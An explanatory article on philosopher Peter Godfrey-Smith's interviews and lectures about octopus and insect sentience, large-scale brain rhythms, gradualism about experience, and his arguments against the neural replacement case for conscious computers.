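# Peter Godfrey-Smith's interviews and lectures on animal minds and machine consciousness

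## Who Godfrey-Smith is, and his appearances up to 2022

Peter Godfrey-Smith is an Australian philosopher of biology, born in Sydney in 1965 and now a professor at the University of Sydney. He studies how evolution produced animals that feel things. His best-known book, *Other Minds* (2016), came out of his time scuba diving with cuttlefish and octopuses. Since 2023 he has also explained, in podcasts and public talks, why he doubts that present computers could be conscious. Before that, interviewers mostly asked him about animals, but his answers already contained much of his later view about computers.

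Godfrey-Smith's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a Sydney degree in 1987, a doctorate from the University of California, San Diego in 1991, and posts at Stanford, the Australian National University, Harvard and the City University of New York. He returned to Sydney half-time in 2015 and full-time in 2017. His doctoral thesis was in the philosophy of mind, but he told Spiteri, in *A Conversation with Peter Godfrey-Smith*, that the mind-body problem then sat "on the back burner" for years while he wrote about natural selection. A year in the Harvard laboratory of the geneticist Richard Lewontin had drawn him to that subject. He has won prizes for books on both subjects, the Lakatos Award for *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) and the Patrick Suppes Prize for *Other Minds*. Unusually for a philosopher, he also lists a series of field papers on a wild octopus species, including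 one from 2022 on octopuses throwing debris.

Three of his seven books form a series for general readers. In *Other Minds*, he asks what sort of intelligence octopuses and their relatives have. According to the Royal Society's book prize page, their intelligence evolved entirely separately from that of mammals and birds. In *Metazoa* (2020), he extends the inquiry to all animals and asks how experience and animal bodies shaped each other. *Living on Earth* (2024) is about how living things have made the planet what it is. Writer's Voice's *Interview Transcript* (2024) introduces it as a reversal of the earlier two books, because its subject is what organisms cause rather than how minds came about.

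### The bay at Manly

On the podcast Mindscape in September 2023, the physicist Sean Carroll asked Godfrey-Smith whether philosophy had led him to dive or the diving had come first, and he said the diving had. He had thought about the evolution of the mind for a long time without getting to know any particular non-human animal well, which he said seems odd in retrospect. While working in the United States and spending the northern summers in Sydney, he happened to buy a tiny apartment next to Cabbage Tree Bay, in the suburb of Manly. The bay had recently become a complete marine sanctuary, where nobody may take anything from the sea. Fishing had emptied it when he was a child.

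Giant cuttlefish led Godfrey-Smith to change direction. These relatives of the octopus grow to about three feet long and change colour continually, and some of them came to look at him. He described this on several programmes, each time saying that the animals seemed as interested in him as he was in them. Octopuses came second, though he now thinks they had been watching him from behind their camouflage the whole time.

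He had no research plan. He told Spiteri that for a while he visited individual cuttlefish week after week, trying to tell them apart, simply because it was interesting. Cuttlefish are molluscs, more closely related to oysters than to fish, and their last common ancestor with humans lived roughly 570 to 600 million years ago. Yet they have large nervous systems and an inquisitive manner, which raised the philosophical question of how he could know what was going on inside them. He also came to suspect that scientific papers make animal behavior look more orderly than it is. He finds everything noisier and more chaotic in the water, and he tries to keep some of that mess in his own field reports.

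### Four words

Godfrey-Smith usually uses *sentience* to mean felt experience of any kind, however faint. Some people take the word to refer more specifically to pleasure and pain.

*Consciousness* is a harder term because its meaning has changed. Godfrey-Smith told Spiteri that when he was a student in Sydney in the 1980s, people talked about three big problems in the philosophy of mind. Intentionality was the problem of how a thought can be about something. Qualia were the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the sting of a burn. Consciousness was something more sophisticated, a reflective awareness that one is having the experience. Since then, largely through the influence of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, the word has come to cover qualia as well, so that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. People who asked whether squid are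 conscious used to mean whether squid have some kind of reflective awareness, but now they mean whether being a squid feels like anything at all, even faintly. Godfrey-Smith thinks the change was a little unhelpful, but he said on Mindscape that he had more or less given up resisting it. In the broad sense, the word means the same as sentience. The older sense is still useful to remember because two people who disagree about whether a shrimp is conscious may only be using the word differently.

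He does not expect the present vocabulary to last, and he does not think that "consciousness" already picks out a natural kind, a real division in the world that only needs explaining. Carroll suggested to him that talk of "what it is like" subtly encourages the view that the mind is not physical. Godfrey-Smith said he had almost the opposite view. He sees an animal as a place where causal lines coming in through the senses meet causal lines going out through action, so evolution has produced things with a *point of view*, and this is entirely physical. Puzzles are bound to arise when such a creature compares how the world looks from its own position with a scientific description that isn't written from any particular position.

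*Functionalism* is the view that a system has a mind because of how it is organised and what its parts do. For a functionalist, pain is whatever inner state is caused by injury and makes the creature withdraw, guard the wound and avoid the cause next time. *Substrate neutrality* is the claim that the physical material does not matter to consciousness as long as the organisation is right, so silicon could serve as well as cells. A functionalist can doubt that silicon would serve, though people often treat the two views as one. If the things that matter include very fine details of what brain cells do, perhaps hardly anything except a cell can do them. Godfrey-Smith was working on these questions well before anyone interviewed him about computers. In 2009 he published a paper on "triviality arguments", which hold that it is far too easy for a physical object to count as having a given functional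 organisation.

### The octopus interviews

Godfrey-Smith's book *Other Minds* led to a series of invitations. On 7 December 2016 he talked with Amy Parish at an event about the octopus brain, the human brain and the evolution of consciousness (Library Foundation of Los Angeles, *Other Minds*, 2016). He also discussed the book on Big Think's podcast *Think Again*. On 7 October 2017 he spoke with the broadcaster Kim Hill on RNZ, New Zealand's public radio, when another "city" of gloomy octopuses, the species he studies, was in the news after being found off the east coast of Australia (RNZ, *Peter Godfrey Smith*). On 26 November 2018 he spent an hour on the second episode of a new podcast, *When We Talk About Animals*, discussing what the octopus can teach us about consciousness (*Peter Godfrey-Smith asks*, 2018).

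RNZ and When We Talk About Animals both offer recordings, the second without a transcript. The programme descriptions for those two conversations and the Los Angeles one are short, and none mentions machines. That is weak evidence about what anyone said, because a two-sentence description reflects what the producers thought would draw an audience, in this case the octopus.

The publicity for *Metazoa* was similar. RNZ advertised *The evolution of animal consciousness* (2020), dated 7 December, as covering the links between the evolution of consciousness and the evolution of animals. Bastian (2021) advertised shrimp, coral and an octopus with multiple "selves" in *Could sea creatures unlock the origins of the mind?*, on the Californian station KCRW. Neither description mentions computers.

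### Philosophy Talk: do minds need neurons?

*Minds and Matter*, an episode of the American radio programme Philosophy Talk, first aired on 13 December 2020. The hosts, Josh Landy and Ray Briggs, asked whether consciousness requires neurons or whether evolution could produce it in other ways. The episode is different because it has a full transcript and its question is close to the later one about machines.

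Godfrey-Smith never gave them a yes or a no. He suggested that felt experience arose several times, perhaps three, four or five, with the conspicuous cases in vertebrates, arthropods such as insects and crabs, and cephalopods. In each group, sensing came to guide action and action came to affect what the animal senses, and he thinks that kind of arrangement is enough for experience. Landy listed some possible marks of a mind (curiosity, integration of the senses, telling self from environment, planning) and asked which was central. Godfrey-Smith answered that they mostly occur together, in an animal that gets things done.

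Godfrey-Smith then changed the question, because he does not think experience is simply on or off. He argues that evolution does not build complicated things that way, so there must have been partial cases in the past and there are probably some in the sea now. *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (Godfrey-Smith, 2021) argues that if materialism is true, experience must have arisen gradually, as nervous systems and behaviour did. He gave Briggs the analogy of waking from sleep, but admitted that other philosophers reject it because they think there has to be a first moment of experience, however dim. He replied that waking doesn't feel like that to him, and that he may just be a dozy sort of person. The analogy is weak evidence, since a sleeper's report can't settle what a half-formed mind would be like, and he claimed only a very partial likeness. The evolutionary argument is stronger.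 Even so, a gradual change in the machinery does not rule out a sharp threshold in what it produces, just as water warms by degrees and then boils, so it is still possible to hold that experience has a first moment.

Godfrey-Smith came closest to answering the hosts' question about neurons when he discussed plants. Until recently, he said, he would have ruled them out because they have no nervous system and because they are not integrated into a single agent as animals are, which he called very important. New findings about what plants can sense and about their internal electrical activity had made him more cautious, but "roughly speaking, I still have plants on the no side." So in 2020 he counted a lack of neurons against a candidate, but it was not his only consideration.

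Briggs asked Godfrey-Smith how humans and octopuses can both have minds if a mind is nothing over and above a brain and their brains are nothing alike. Briggs also suggested an answer. Boiling is nothing over and above what the molecules in a pot are doing, yet many different arrangements of molecules count as boiling. Godfrey-Smith thought this was a rather good analogy, but accepting it did not commit him to substrate neutrality. The arrangements differ only in where the molecules are, and all of them involve hot liquid turning to vapour, which does not happen in a computer model of the pot.

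Godfrey-Smith dislikes saying that the brain *makes* experience, as though experience were an end product. In his view, certain activity in a certain kind of animal is experience, and to have a mind is to be on the inside of that activity. One listener wrote in that the whole puzzle was a mistake of language, in which a process is treated as a thing. Godfrey-Smith sided with this listener against another who held that minds cannot be brains, but he thought it is surprising that brain activity is enough for experience. He said we will have to learn new things about the physical world before it stops being surprising.

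Near the end, Landy asked whether there could be something a bit weird going on in nature, and Godfrey-Smith agreed. He said philosophers have had too dry a picture of matter. While writing *Metazoa*, he was struck by the importance of large-scale electrical rhythms in the brains of a great many animals, including humans. Hans Berger, who first found these rhythms, took them for evidence of extrasensory perception. Godfrey-Smith doesn't, but he said they make a brain very different from the bare signalling network that people tend to imagine. His later doubts about computers rely heavily on this idea.

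Nobody in the studio drew the connection. Machines came up only before he joined the programme and after he left. Landy joked beforehand that a phone is smart too, Briggs later recommended Greg Egan's fiction about machine minds, and the closing comic monologue had a line on Turing tests. The hosts spent their remaining time with him on ethics. He told them he now thinks there is much more experience in the world than he once believed, that factory farming is abhorrent, and that he would rather be a wild shrimp that gets caught than a farmed one.

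### Machines come up, 2021 and 2022

In October 2021 he recorded two interviews. One was for Recall This Book, a podcast run from Brandeis University, with two undergraduates as guest hosts. The notes to a later re-release, New Books in Environmental Studies' *Other Minds with Peter Godfrey-Smith (EF, JP)* (2024), give "What is it Like to be an Octopus?" as a suggested title. They list the line addressed to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, among the works mentioned, but don't show who brought it up or whether any discussion of machine consciousness followed.

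The other interview, by Spiteri for the Undergraduate Philosophy Journal of Australasia, is mostly about Godfrey-Smith's student years and career, but it also includes a substantive answer about computers. When Spiteri asked him to define consciousness, he listed among the open questions whether a mind has to be made of cells, or has to be alive, and whether a computer could be conscious. Spiteri then described a research programme, favoured by some cognitive scientists, that tries to understand consciousness by collecting all the data it can from a brain and simulating it.

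Godfrey-Smith has no objection to using a computer as a scientific tool, like any other model. But he called it "a big extra step" to treat the running program as a second instance of whatever the brain is doing. Even an excellent simulation of the weather is not weather. He said he was more wary than many philosophers of some projects in "strong AI", the idea that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind.

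The weather example will not persuade a committed functionalist. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, but the comparison works only if experience is more like a storm than like a sum, since a simulated sum is still a sum. Godfrey-Smith thought experience was more like the storm because of his reading of neuroscience, where he saw a steadily growing role for brain activity other than one neuron making the next one fire. Computational models usually leave that activity out. He called himself an amateur observer of neuroscience who should not be too confident, and said he was "a bit skeptical" of such projects, at least in their present forms.

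Judging by their advance notices, the lectures of 2022 returned to animals. In June he gave four in Paris on receiving the Jean Nicod Prize. The abstracts in Institut Jean Nicod's *Conférences et Prix Jean-Nicod 2022* (2022) explain experience partly by the evolution of agency and subjectivity and partly by some particular characteristics of nervous systems. They also list a discussion of multiple realizability, the idea that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems, which is the usual basis for substrate neutrality, but they don't mention computers. On 13 October he gave the Dyason Lecture at the State Library of New South Wales. The questions in AAHPSSS's *The Evolution of Sentience* (2022), the notice from the Australasian society that hosted it, cover pain in insects, then octopuses, and end with "How about plants?" Six months later he lectured at Harvard on nearly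 the same subject, and the abstract in Harvard Department of Philosophy's *Whitehead Lectures* (2023) continues beyond plants to all life and then to computer systems.

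## The 2023 Mindscape interview: animal evidence and what brains do

Godfrey-Smith explained his reasons at length in the Mindscape interview that Sean Carroll released on 11 September 2023. Most of the conversation was about animals. He discussed computers in only a few sentences, saying he no longer believed the arguments that a properly programmed one would be conscious. He offered instead a view of what nervous systems do, which he had reached through work on octopuses, bees and especially flies.

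### As distant as a bee

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was also that of humans and bees. Godfrey-Smith described it as probably a flattened worm about a centimetre long, with a simple nervous system and perhaps eye spots. Specialists he trusts, such as the neuroscientist Gáspár Jékely, now lean towards a date of about 565 million years ago, a little later than the one in *Other Minds*. On either date, it lived before the Cambrian explosion, which began about 540 million years ago. Predation then became common, and an animal that couldn't keep track of those around it was likely to be eaten. Complex behaviour evolved after that, separately in several lineages.

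The common octopus has about 500 million neurons, two thirds of them outside the central brain, mostly in the arms. To explain this number, Godfrey-Smith likes a suggestion from a textbook by Roger Hanlon and John Messenger that the octopus needed a large nervous system just to control its body. An octopus arm has no fixed elbow and can bend anywhere, so the nervous system has to control many details of movement that our skeleton fixes for us. He thinks that once the octopus had all those neurons, becoming curious and flexible was a fairly easy step.

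Godfrey-Smith warned Carroll against reading much into the octopus's neuron count. A bee has about a million neurons, a five-hundredth as many as an octopus, yet Lars Chittka's laboratory has shown that one bee can watch another solve a problem and then solve it herself. There are only hints that octopuses can do this.

He has also begun to resist calling octopuses "smart", because the word suggests the way a crow solves problems. A crow with a new problem may look at it for a while and then do the right thing, apparently having thought it through. An octopus takes hold of the object and manipulates it with arms that taste whatever they touch. He would not put octopuses in the same class as crows and parrots for the crow's kind of thinking, though octopuses learn well, recognise individual people, and often seem to wait until nobody is looking before they try to escape.

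### Evidence of pain

None of this shows that an octopus feels anything. For evidence that it does, Godfrey-Smith relied mainly on an experiment by the biologist Robyn Crook. She let small octopuses explore a box with a striped chamber at one end and a spotted one at the other, and noted which each animal preferred. The next day she injected eight of them with dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm and seven with salt water, then shut each animal in its preferred chamber for twenty minutes. When the octopuses could choose again some hours later, the eight given acid avoided that chamber, while the seven given salt water showed no change.

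To test relief, Crook then numbed the injection site with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, before shutting each animal in the chamber it had liked less. Octopuses with acid in the arm came to prefer that chamber, but those without acid did not, so the drug was not simply pleasant in itself. The animals injected with acid also groomed the spot with their beaks and stripped away a little skin. Edgar Walters, who had given Crook feedback on the work, said in the Scientific American article *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain* that nobody had done such a test as carefully on any invertebrate.

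Crook concluded that octopuses feel pain. Godfrey-Smith said only that it is now quite likely. He explained that people used to ask whether an octopus was feeling pain or only showing a reflex. After Crook's experiment, someone who denies the pain has to say that the animal remembers where it was hurt, seeks out relief and tends the wound, all without any experience. That possibility is hard to rule out, and he doesn't expect a proof for a very long time.

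Schnell, Browning and colleagues take a similar attitude in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, their review of evidence up to 2024. They use eight criteria, four about the nervous system and its response to drugs and four about behaviour. They treat meeting a criterion as raising the probability of sentience without proving it. Octopuses meet seven of the criteria, cuttlefish and squid four, and nautiluses one. The lower counts reflect missing research, since the reviewers were not confident that any group had failed any criterion.

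One of those criteria is whether an animal will trade off harm against reward. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested this with 41 foraging bees. Each bee could drink from a pair of feeders with a 40% sugar solution or from a pair of another colour, which held 10, 20, 30 or 40% depending on the group. All the feeders started at room temperature, and then the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C.

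When all the feeders were equally sweet, the share of visits to the rich pair fell from about half to 30% once that pair was heated. The weaker the alternatives were, the more the bees put up with the heat. They also made fewer landings without feeding as the trial went on, which suggests that they had learned to choose by colour or position instead of sampling each feeder. A choice based on memory has to involve the brain, whereas a bee might flinch from a hot surface by reflex. The statistical support for the trade-off is modest (p = 0.039), and Gibbons and colleagues say their result is consistent with pain but "not a formal proof".

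Godfrey-Smith told Carroll he used to be wary about insect experience but is now much less so, mostly because of the bee research, though he added that bees are special insects. For octopuses, he argued from how often they do new things. People do many things unconsciously, but the evidence for this doesn't extend to new sequences of action, and he thinks consciousness researchers such as Stanislas Dehaene would accept novel, organised behaviour as an indicator of consciousness. That indicator is based on humans, though, and applying it to octopuses assumes that it also holds for a brain that evolved separately.

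### Two pictures of the brain

Carroll asked which features of a nervous system lead to sentience, given that an octopus's is so unlike ours. Godfrey-Smith answered by describing two views of what a brain is.

One view is that the brain is a network. A neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, which makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. On this view, only the pattern of influence between cells matters, and everything else going on in the brain just keeps it alive. Godfrey-Smith thinks this modern view isn't far from the old comparison of brains to telephone exchanges. It favours substrate neutrality, because very different physical things could form the same network.

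The other picture includes the network and also what he calls large-scale dynamic patterns. Charged particles constantly move across the membranes of brain cells, often in amounts too small to set off a spike. When these movements rise and fall together over much of a brain, they make rhythms that an EEG can detect through electrodes on the scalp. The small movements affect when neurons fire, and are affected by the firing in turn. He took this account of two interacting processes from Bruno van Swinderen, who studies flies at the University of Queensland.

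Many people have regarded the rhythms as a mere side effect of brain activity. Decades ago, Francis Crick and Christof Koch argued instead that rhythms of around 40 cycles a second might be important to consciousness. Wolf Singer and others suggested that such rhythms bind the parts of a perceived scene together. Godfrey-Smith found this interesting but assumed it was a quirk of vertebrate brains, until he met van Swinderen and learned that flies have something similar. He said this changed his whole view of what a nervous system is.

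Carroll argues against strong emergence, the idea that a whole can have powers that the physics of its parts doesn't account for, but he saw no conflict here. An electron responds only to its immediate surroundings, but a neuron is much more complicated and might well respond to more than the cells wired to it, just as people respond to events far beyond their circle of acquaintances. Godfrey-Smith avoids the word "emergence". He regards the rhythms as ordinary biology, surprising only to someone who assumed that a brain is only a network.

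### The unity of experience

He thinks the rhythms may explain why experience is unified. A person may be looking at a screen and hearing a voice while the chair, the temperature of the room, a mood and a recent cup of coffee all make some difference in the background. The person experiences all of this together. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, the text of a talk he gave to a New York University programme the following month, Godfrey-Smith (2023) calls the total way things feel to someone at a moment an *experiential profile*.

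If part of a brain's activity is a pattern spanning much of the brain, then a sound, a touch or a drop in energy will each disturb that pattern. Its state at any moment therefore depends on all of them, and no further mechanism has to gather the signals together. On Mindscape, Godfrey-Smith called this "integration for free". He credited the idea to several people. The earliest was Mac Passano, who studied electrical rhythms in jellyfish-like animals and proposed a version of it in 1963.

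The match between the two is suggestive but does not yet explain anything. Stones thrown into a pond all disturb the same surface, and nobody supposes that the pond has a unified experience. Godfrey-Smith can answer this objection because the rhythms are only one part of his account. The other part is having a point of view, which a pond lacks. In the New York text he calls the two parts together the *neural dynamics of subjectivity*. He admits that the relation between them is uncertain, and he presents the role of the rhythms as a conjecture. A harder objection is that a network can also combine signals if enough of its connections converge, so the unity of experience alone is no reason to prefer the second picture of the brain to the first.

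The octopus is another test of the idea. Its arms often seem to explore by themselves, and a severed arm can crawl for a while. The connections between the central brain and the arms don't look suited to detailed control. But experiments by Tamar Gutnick and her collaborators show that an octopus can guide a single arm by sight when it has reason to. Godfrey-Smith compared the animal to a conductor in charge of jazz musicians. He wondered whether its experience might have no centre, and said that we have trouble imagining this. If he is right about the rhythms, the answer should depend partly on whether they extend into the arms or stop at the central brain, which researchers could try to measure.

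### The fly experiments

The New York text gives the details of the fly work. In a 2003 study, van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's visual field while recording from its brain. They found a slow wave and a faster response at 20 to 30 cycles a second (the "beta" range). Reward changed the fast response but not the slow one. The fast response was sensitive to the object's shape but not to how the object and its background were lit, while the slow wave was sensitive to the lighting but not the shape. In a sleep-like state, the fast response largely faded and the slow wave persisted. These results are roughly what one would expect if the fast response had to do with paying attention to objects.

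The second study, *Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked to attended visual features* (Grabowska, Jeans and colleagues, 2020), examined what the fast rhythm does when two objects compete for a fly's attention. The researchers recorded from the central complex, a region of the fly brain involved in navigation and decisions. Each object flickered at its own rate, which served as a tag because it shows up in the brain activity of a fly attending to that object. In an earlier experiment of this type, *Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain* (2012), the tags were 7 and 9 Hz, well below the beta range.

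Flies usually prefer larger objects, and in the control condition their brain activity matched the larger object's tag more closely. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain, to associate the smaller object with reward. Afterward, the flies were more likely to attend to it. The fly's own 20–30 Hz rhythm also became phase locked to the smaller object's tag, meaning that the timing of the rhythm stayed constant relative to the flicker.

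"Reward" may be too narrow a word for the circuit the researchers switched on. Grabowska's summary for the German research funder DFG, *Entschlüsselung von neuronalen Mechanismen der Steuerung von Aufmerksamkeit im zentralen Nervensystem*, describes it as also involved in arousal and aggression. More importantly, the experimenters changed what the fly attended to and found that the rhythm changed too, but they did not test whether changing the rhythm would change attention. The result is therefore consistent with the rhythm having a function or being only a by-product.

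Attention is also different from experience. The 2022 review *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* treats the fly's response as a possible sign that the fly subjectively experiences the object, but calls for experiments to test whether the fly is only sorting things automatically into good and bad by evolved rules.

Godfrey-Smith also draws on sleep research. In *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, Van De Poll and van Swinderen (2021) argue that "active sleep", in which a sleeping animal's brain looks awake, is widespread beyond mammals and birds, citing evidence from fish, cuttlefish and flies, among others. This supports his claim that features of brain activity connected with experience don't require a cortex. But the same review describes activity at roughly 15 to 30 Hz in sleeping crayfish, so a rhythm in that range evidently doesn't have to mean that an animal is attending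 to its surroundings.

### Do the rhythms matter?

Ned Block, a philosopher of mind who also favours a biological view of consciousness, asked Godfrey-Smith about modern electric lights and similar devices, which flicker at various frequencies and might affect the rhythms in our brains. If those rhythms matter so much to consciousness, why does the flicker have no obvious effect on experience? Godfrey-Smith wrote only "Good question" in reply.

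The fly results make the question more pressing because they show a brain rhythm synchronizing with an external flicker. Godfrey-Smith could say that experience depends on the broad form of the pattern and that a flicker disturbs only its fine timing. He would then need to specify which features of the pattern matter, which he hasn't done so far.

Research on people since the interview has not settled the matter. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), supporters of the two rival theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on what each theory predicted, then measured the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts are connected, predicted sustained synchronisation within the back of the cortex, which the researchers did not find.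 They did find synchronisation between frontal and early visual areas that varied with what the person was seeing.

Godfrey-Smith had never committed to the prediction that failed. The positive finding fits his view better, though it too leaves open whether the synchrony is part of the experience or just accompanies it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026) argues that the test's more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. Godfrey-Smith is backing one of several serious hypotheses. A November 2026 review, *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, lists synchronised rhythms as one candidate for the basis of experience, alongside local feedback loops in the cortex, a brain-wide "workspace" and loops through the thalamus.

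### Gradual or sudden

Godfrey-Smith had already used evolution to argue for gradualism, and he thinks his view of the brain makes gradualism almost inevitable. Nervous systems come in all sizes and degrees of complexity, and ways of sensing and acting also range from simple to complex. He counts many vertebrates, octopuses, crustaceans and bees as sentient, and he wonders whether earthworms and starfish are in a gray area.

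At a conference on animal minds at New York University, some prominent philosophers told him that this cannot be right because there is either something it is like to be a creature or there isn't, with nothing in between. He replied that they were treating a phrase as if it settled the facts. He told Carroll that "something it is like" is a helpful way to point at the problem, but that we know far too little to infer the form of the solution from it.

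In the New York text he distinguishes two positions. *Weak gradualism* allows a sharp line between no experience and a minimal amount, with degrees only above the line. *Strong gradualism* has no sharp line anywhere. He thinks the strong version is likely, although it complicates the question of which animals deserve moral consideration. His critics at the conference could accept the weak version without retracting anything they had said.

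Carroll suggested a comparison with life, and Godfrey-Smith replied that biologists have partly explained life and partly dissolved it. They found one cluster of properties involving energy use and self-maintenance, and another involving reproduction and evolution. Viruses have the second without a metabolism of their own, and nobody needs to decide whether they are really alive. In some accounts of life's origin, a deep-sea setting kept chemical cycles from diffusing away, and the cycles slowly came to build their own boundaries. It would be a misunderstanding to look for the moment when such a cycle became a living cell. This shows that a division that once looked sharp can blur as knowledge grows. But biologists study life from the outside, whereas the conviction that experience is all or nothing comes from having experiences, so the comparison may not persuade someone who holds that conviction.

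A more serious objection comes from physics. Carroll raised the possibility of a phase transition, a sudden change like water boiling. Godfrey-Smith had heard a sharper version a couple of years earlier, after an online talk, from a woman whose name he regretted not writing down. She said that large-scale rhythms can appear suddenly, under the right conditions, after only a small change in the underlying material. The rhythms he had added to the network picture might therefore have appeared all at once. He told Carroll that this was a very good point and that he had to be open to suddenness, though the diversity of living animals still made a sharp line seem artificial to him.

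If there was a sudden step, it may have come early. Godfrey-Smith notes that flies, with about 200,000 neurons, have these rhythmic patterns, and so does *Hydra*, a jellyfish-like animal with a few thousand neurons at most. If the step came when the rhythms began, almost every animal whose sentience people argue about would be past it, including the earthworms and starfish in his gray area. He would have to settle for weak gradualism, but most of what he says about particular animals could still be true.

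### A solitary mind

Near the end, Carroll asked about externalism, the idea that something that seems to be inside us depends on how we relate to the outside world. Two recent guests had made similar arguments, Brian Lowery about the self and Hugo Mercier about the reasons we give for our actions. Carroll wondered whether consciousness might be social in the same way.

Godfrey-Smith said that if his view is anywhere near right, consciousness is not social in origin. He thought much else in the human mind is, and his main example was inner speech, which the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky regarded as a powerful tool for thinking. Language could only have developed between people, but people can also use it silently on their own, which Godfrey-Smith called a gift from the public to the private. Inner speech helps to explain what human consciousness is like.

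Godfrey-Smith thinks the octopus shows that consciousness in general doesn't require company. Most octopuses meet few others except to mate, though at one site off the Australian coast a dozen or more live within a few metres of each other and have to get along. He says an octopus may also have "a somewhat messed up self", but he still thinks there is very good evidence that it is conscious.

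## The October 2023 New York University talk: computers, robots and animals

On 4 October 2023, about three weeks after the Mindscape interview came out, Godfrey-Smith gave an online talk to New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program. It is his fullest public treatment of AI, and he posted the text with footnotes answering questions from the audience. The advance notice, NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program's *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds with Peter Godfrey-Smith* (2023), summarized his conclusion that a machine would probably need to resemble a brain more closely than people often assume before it could be conscious. He had said on Mindscape that he no longer believed the arguments for conscious computers, and in this talk he explained what he thinks is wrong with them.

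### Replacing a brain cell by cell

Godfrey-Smith describes the familiar view as a combination of functionalism and substrate neutrality, which implies that a suitably programmed computer could in principle have a human mind. On this view, flies and AI systems are uncertain cases for much the same reason. Nobody knows exactly which features of our brains' organisation matter, so nobody can be sure whether a fly or a program has them.

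Much of the view's appeal comes from the neural replacement argument. Godfrey-Smith thinks Zenon Pylyshyn may have been the first to give it, in 1980, and David Chalmers developed it in detail in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). It goes roughly like this:

1. A surgeon replaces one neuron in a person's brain with an artificial part that responds to every input just as the neuron did.
2. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person behaves as before, and still says that coffee smells good and that nothing feels different.
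3. The surgeon repeats the swap until no neurons remain.
4. If artificial parts can't support experience, then the person's experience either vanished at a single swap or faded along the way, while the person chatted as usual and noticed nothing.
5. Both are hard to believe, so the experience survives, and the material doesn't matter.

In another version, which Chalmers calls "dancing qualia", someone switches control back and forth between the neurons and their artificial counterparts. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar uses a version of this to go well beyond Chalmers's conclusion. He argues that a system's inner workings don't matter, so anything with the same inputs and outputs as a human brain would have the same experiences.

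### No perfect duplicate

Godfrey-Smith objects to the first step, because an artificial part would never do *exactly* what the neuron did. Two things may match on a coarse description of what they do but differ on a finer one, so functional sameness is a matter of degree. He thinks it doesn't really make sense to talk about a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in some other material.

Timing is his simplest example. How long some brain processes take clearly matters, as does whether others happen together. Other details of timing probably matter very little, but changing them still slightly changes what the brain does. Functionalists have tended to ignore this because their standard descriptions list a system's states and their order, but not their durations. Under such a description, Microsoft Word is the same program on two machines even if it runs faster on one of them.

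Chalmers wrote in *Reality+* (2022) that a perfect simulation would include any process that makes a difference to how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith says that an extra millisecond counts as a difference, though a tiny one, and that if the process is the basis of an experience, the experience is very slightly different too. As the surgeon replaces more neurons, the differences accumulate: "First a little, then a lot." The person's behaviour will also change in small ways, so the argument gives no reason to think that experience stays the same.

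The following example, which is not Godfrey-Smith's, shows how small delays can add up. A 40 Hz rhythm has a cycle of 25 milliseconds, so a delay of 1 millisecond shifts a signal's phase by 14.4 degrees. If the signal passes through ten replacement parts in a row and each is 1 millisecond slow, it arrives 144 degrees out of phase. At 180 degrees, its peaks would line up with the rhythm's troughs. A coarse description would not record a fault in any of the ten parts.

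The illustration assumes that all the delays go in the same direction and that nothing corrects them. Delays in parallel paths would not add up like this, and rhythms that influence each other often synchronize again. So whether small differences grow into large ones is an empirical question.

A functionalist can also include timing in the functional description. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort objections to digital consciousness by how much each would rule out. They discuss Derek Shiller's puzzle about what would happen to an experience if someone paused the computation behind it for a thousand years, and conclude that a theory could make timing part of the computation and still be functionalist in spirit. A fast enough computer might then meet the timing requirement.

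Godfrey-Smith credits this line of thought to the philosopher Rosa Cao. Around 2006 he was teaching a standard philosophy of mind course at Harvard, which went from dualism to functionalism. Cao, who was moving from neuroscience into philosophy, sat in and kept objecting to the idea that the biological details were irrelevant, and eventually he started to agree with her. Her own case relies on more than timing. As Campero and colleagues summarise it, a neuron's response depends on its history and on which chemicals reach which parts of it, and it constantly modifies itself, so an artificial part that did all this would have to be very like a neuron.

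### Chalmers and Block

Chalmers objected at the talk that brains are noisy. The result of a neuron's operation varies within a band of possibilities. An artificial part whose result falls within that band does as well as the neuron reliably can, so a close approximation is enough.

Godfrey-Smith answered that the noise is itself a fine-grained difference between living systems and computers. He added that normal activity changes neurons, so the "rules" a replacement part would have to follow are always changing. Comparing a neuron with its replacement over a single operation therefore misses how the differences compound over time.

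This answer shows that the two systems will diverge, but not that the divergence matters to experience. Noise compounds in ordinary brains too. If someone could live the same year twice, the two histories would differ in many small ways, and the person would be conscious in both. Godfrey-Smith needs a difference that biological noise never produces, and the large-scale rhythms may provide one. Noise doesn't stop ions from moving across cell membranes, but replacing every cell with a chip could. The argument would then depend on the importance of the rhythms rather than the accumulation of small differences.

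Ned Block makes a different objection, that the replacement argument begs the question. Even if the new parts left behaviour unchanged, the argument would still have to prove that experience could not have changed. In an exchange with Michael Tye, Block mentioned processes that might be impossible to copy, such as the slow spread of neurotransmitters through the fluid between cells, but he set them aside and granted the scenario. Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees with Block, but thinks that granting the scenario concedes too much, because anyone who accepts that the altered brain works in exactly the same way is under a lot of pressure to accept that it feels the same.

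The two also disagree about which biological feature might matter. Block suggests the constant conversion of electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Godfrey-Smith replies that any fairly complex nervous system may need this, since a purely chemical one would be slow and a purely electrical one could not easily rewire itself through learning. He doesn't yet see how the conversion would help explain experience.

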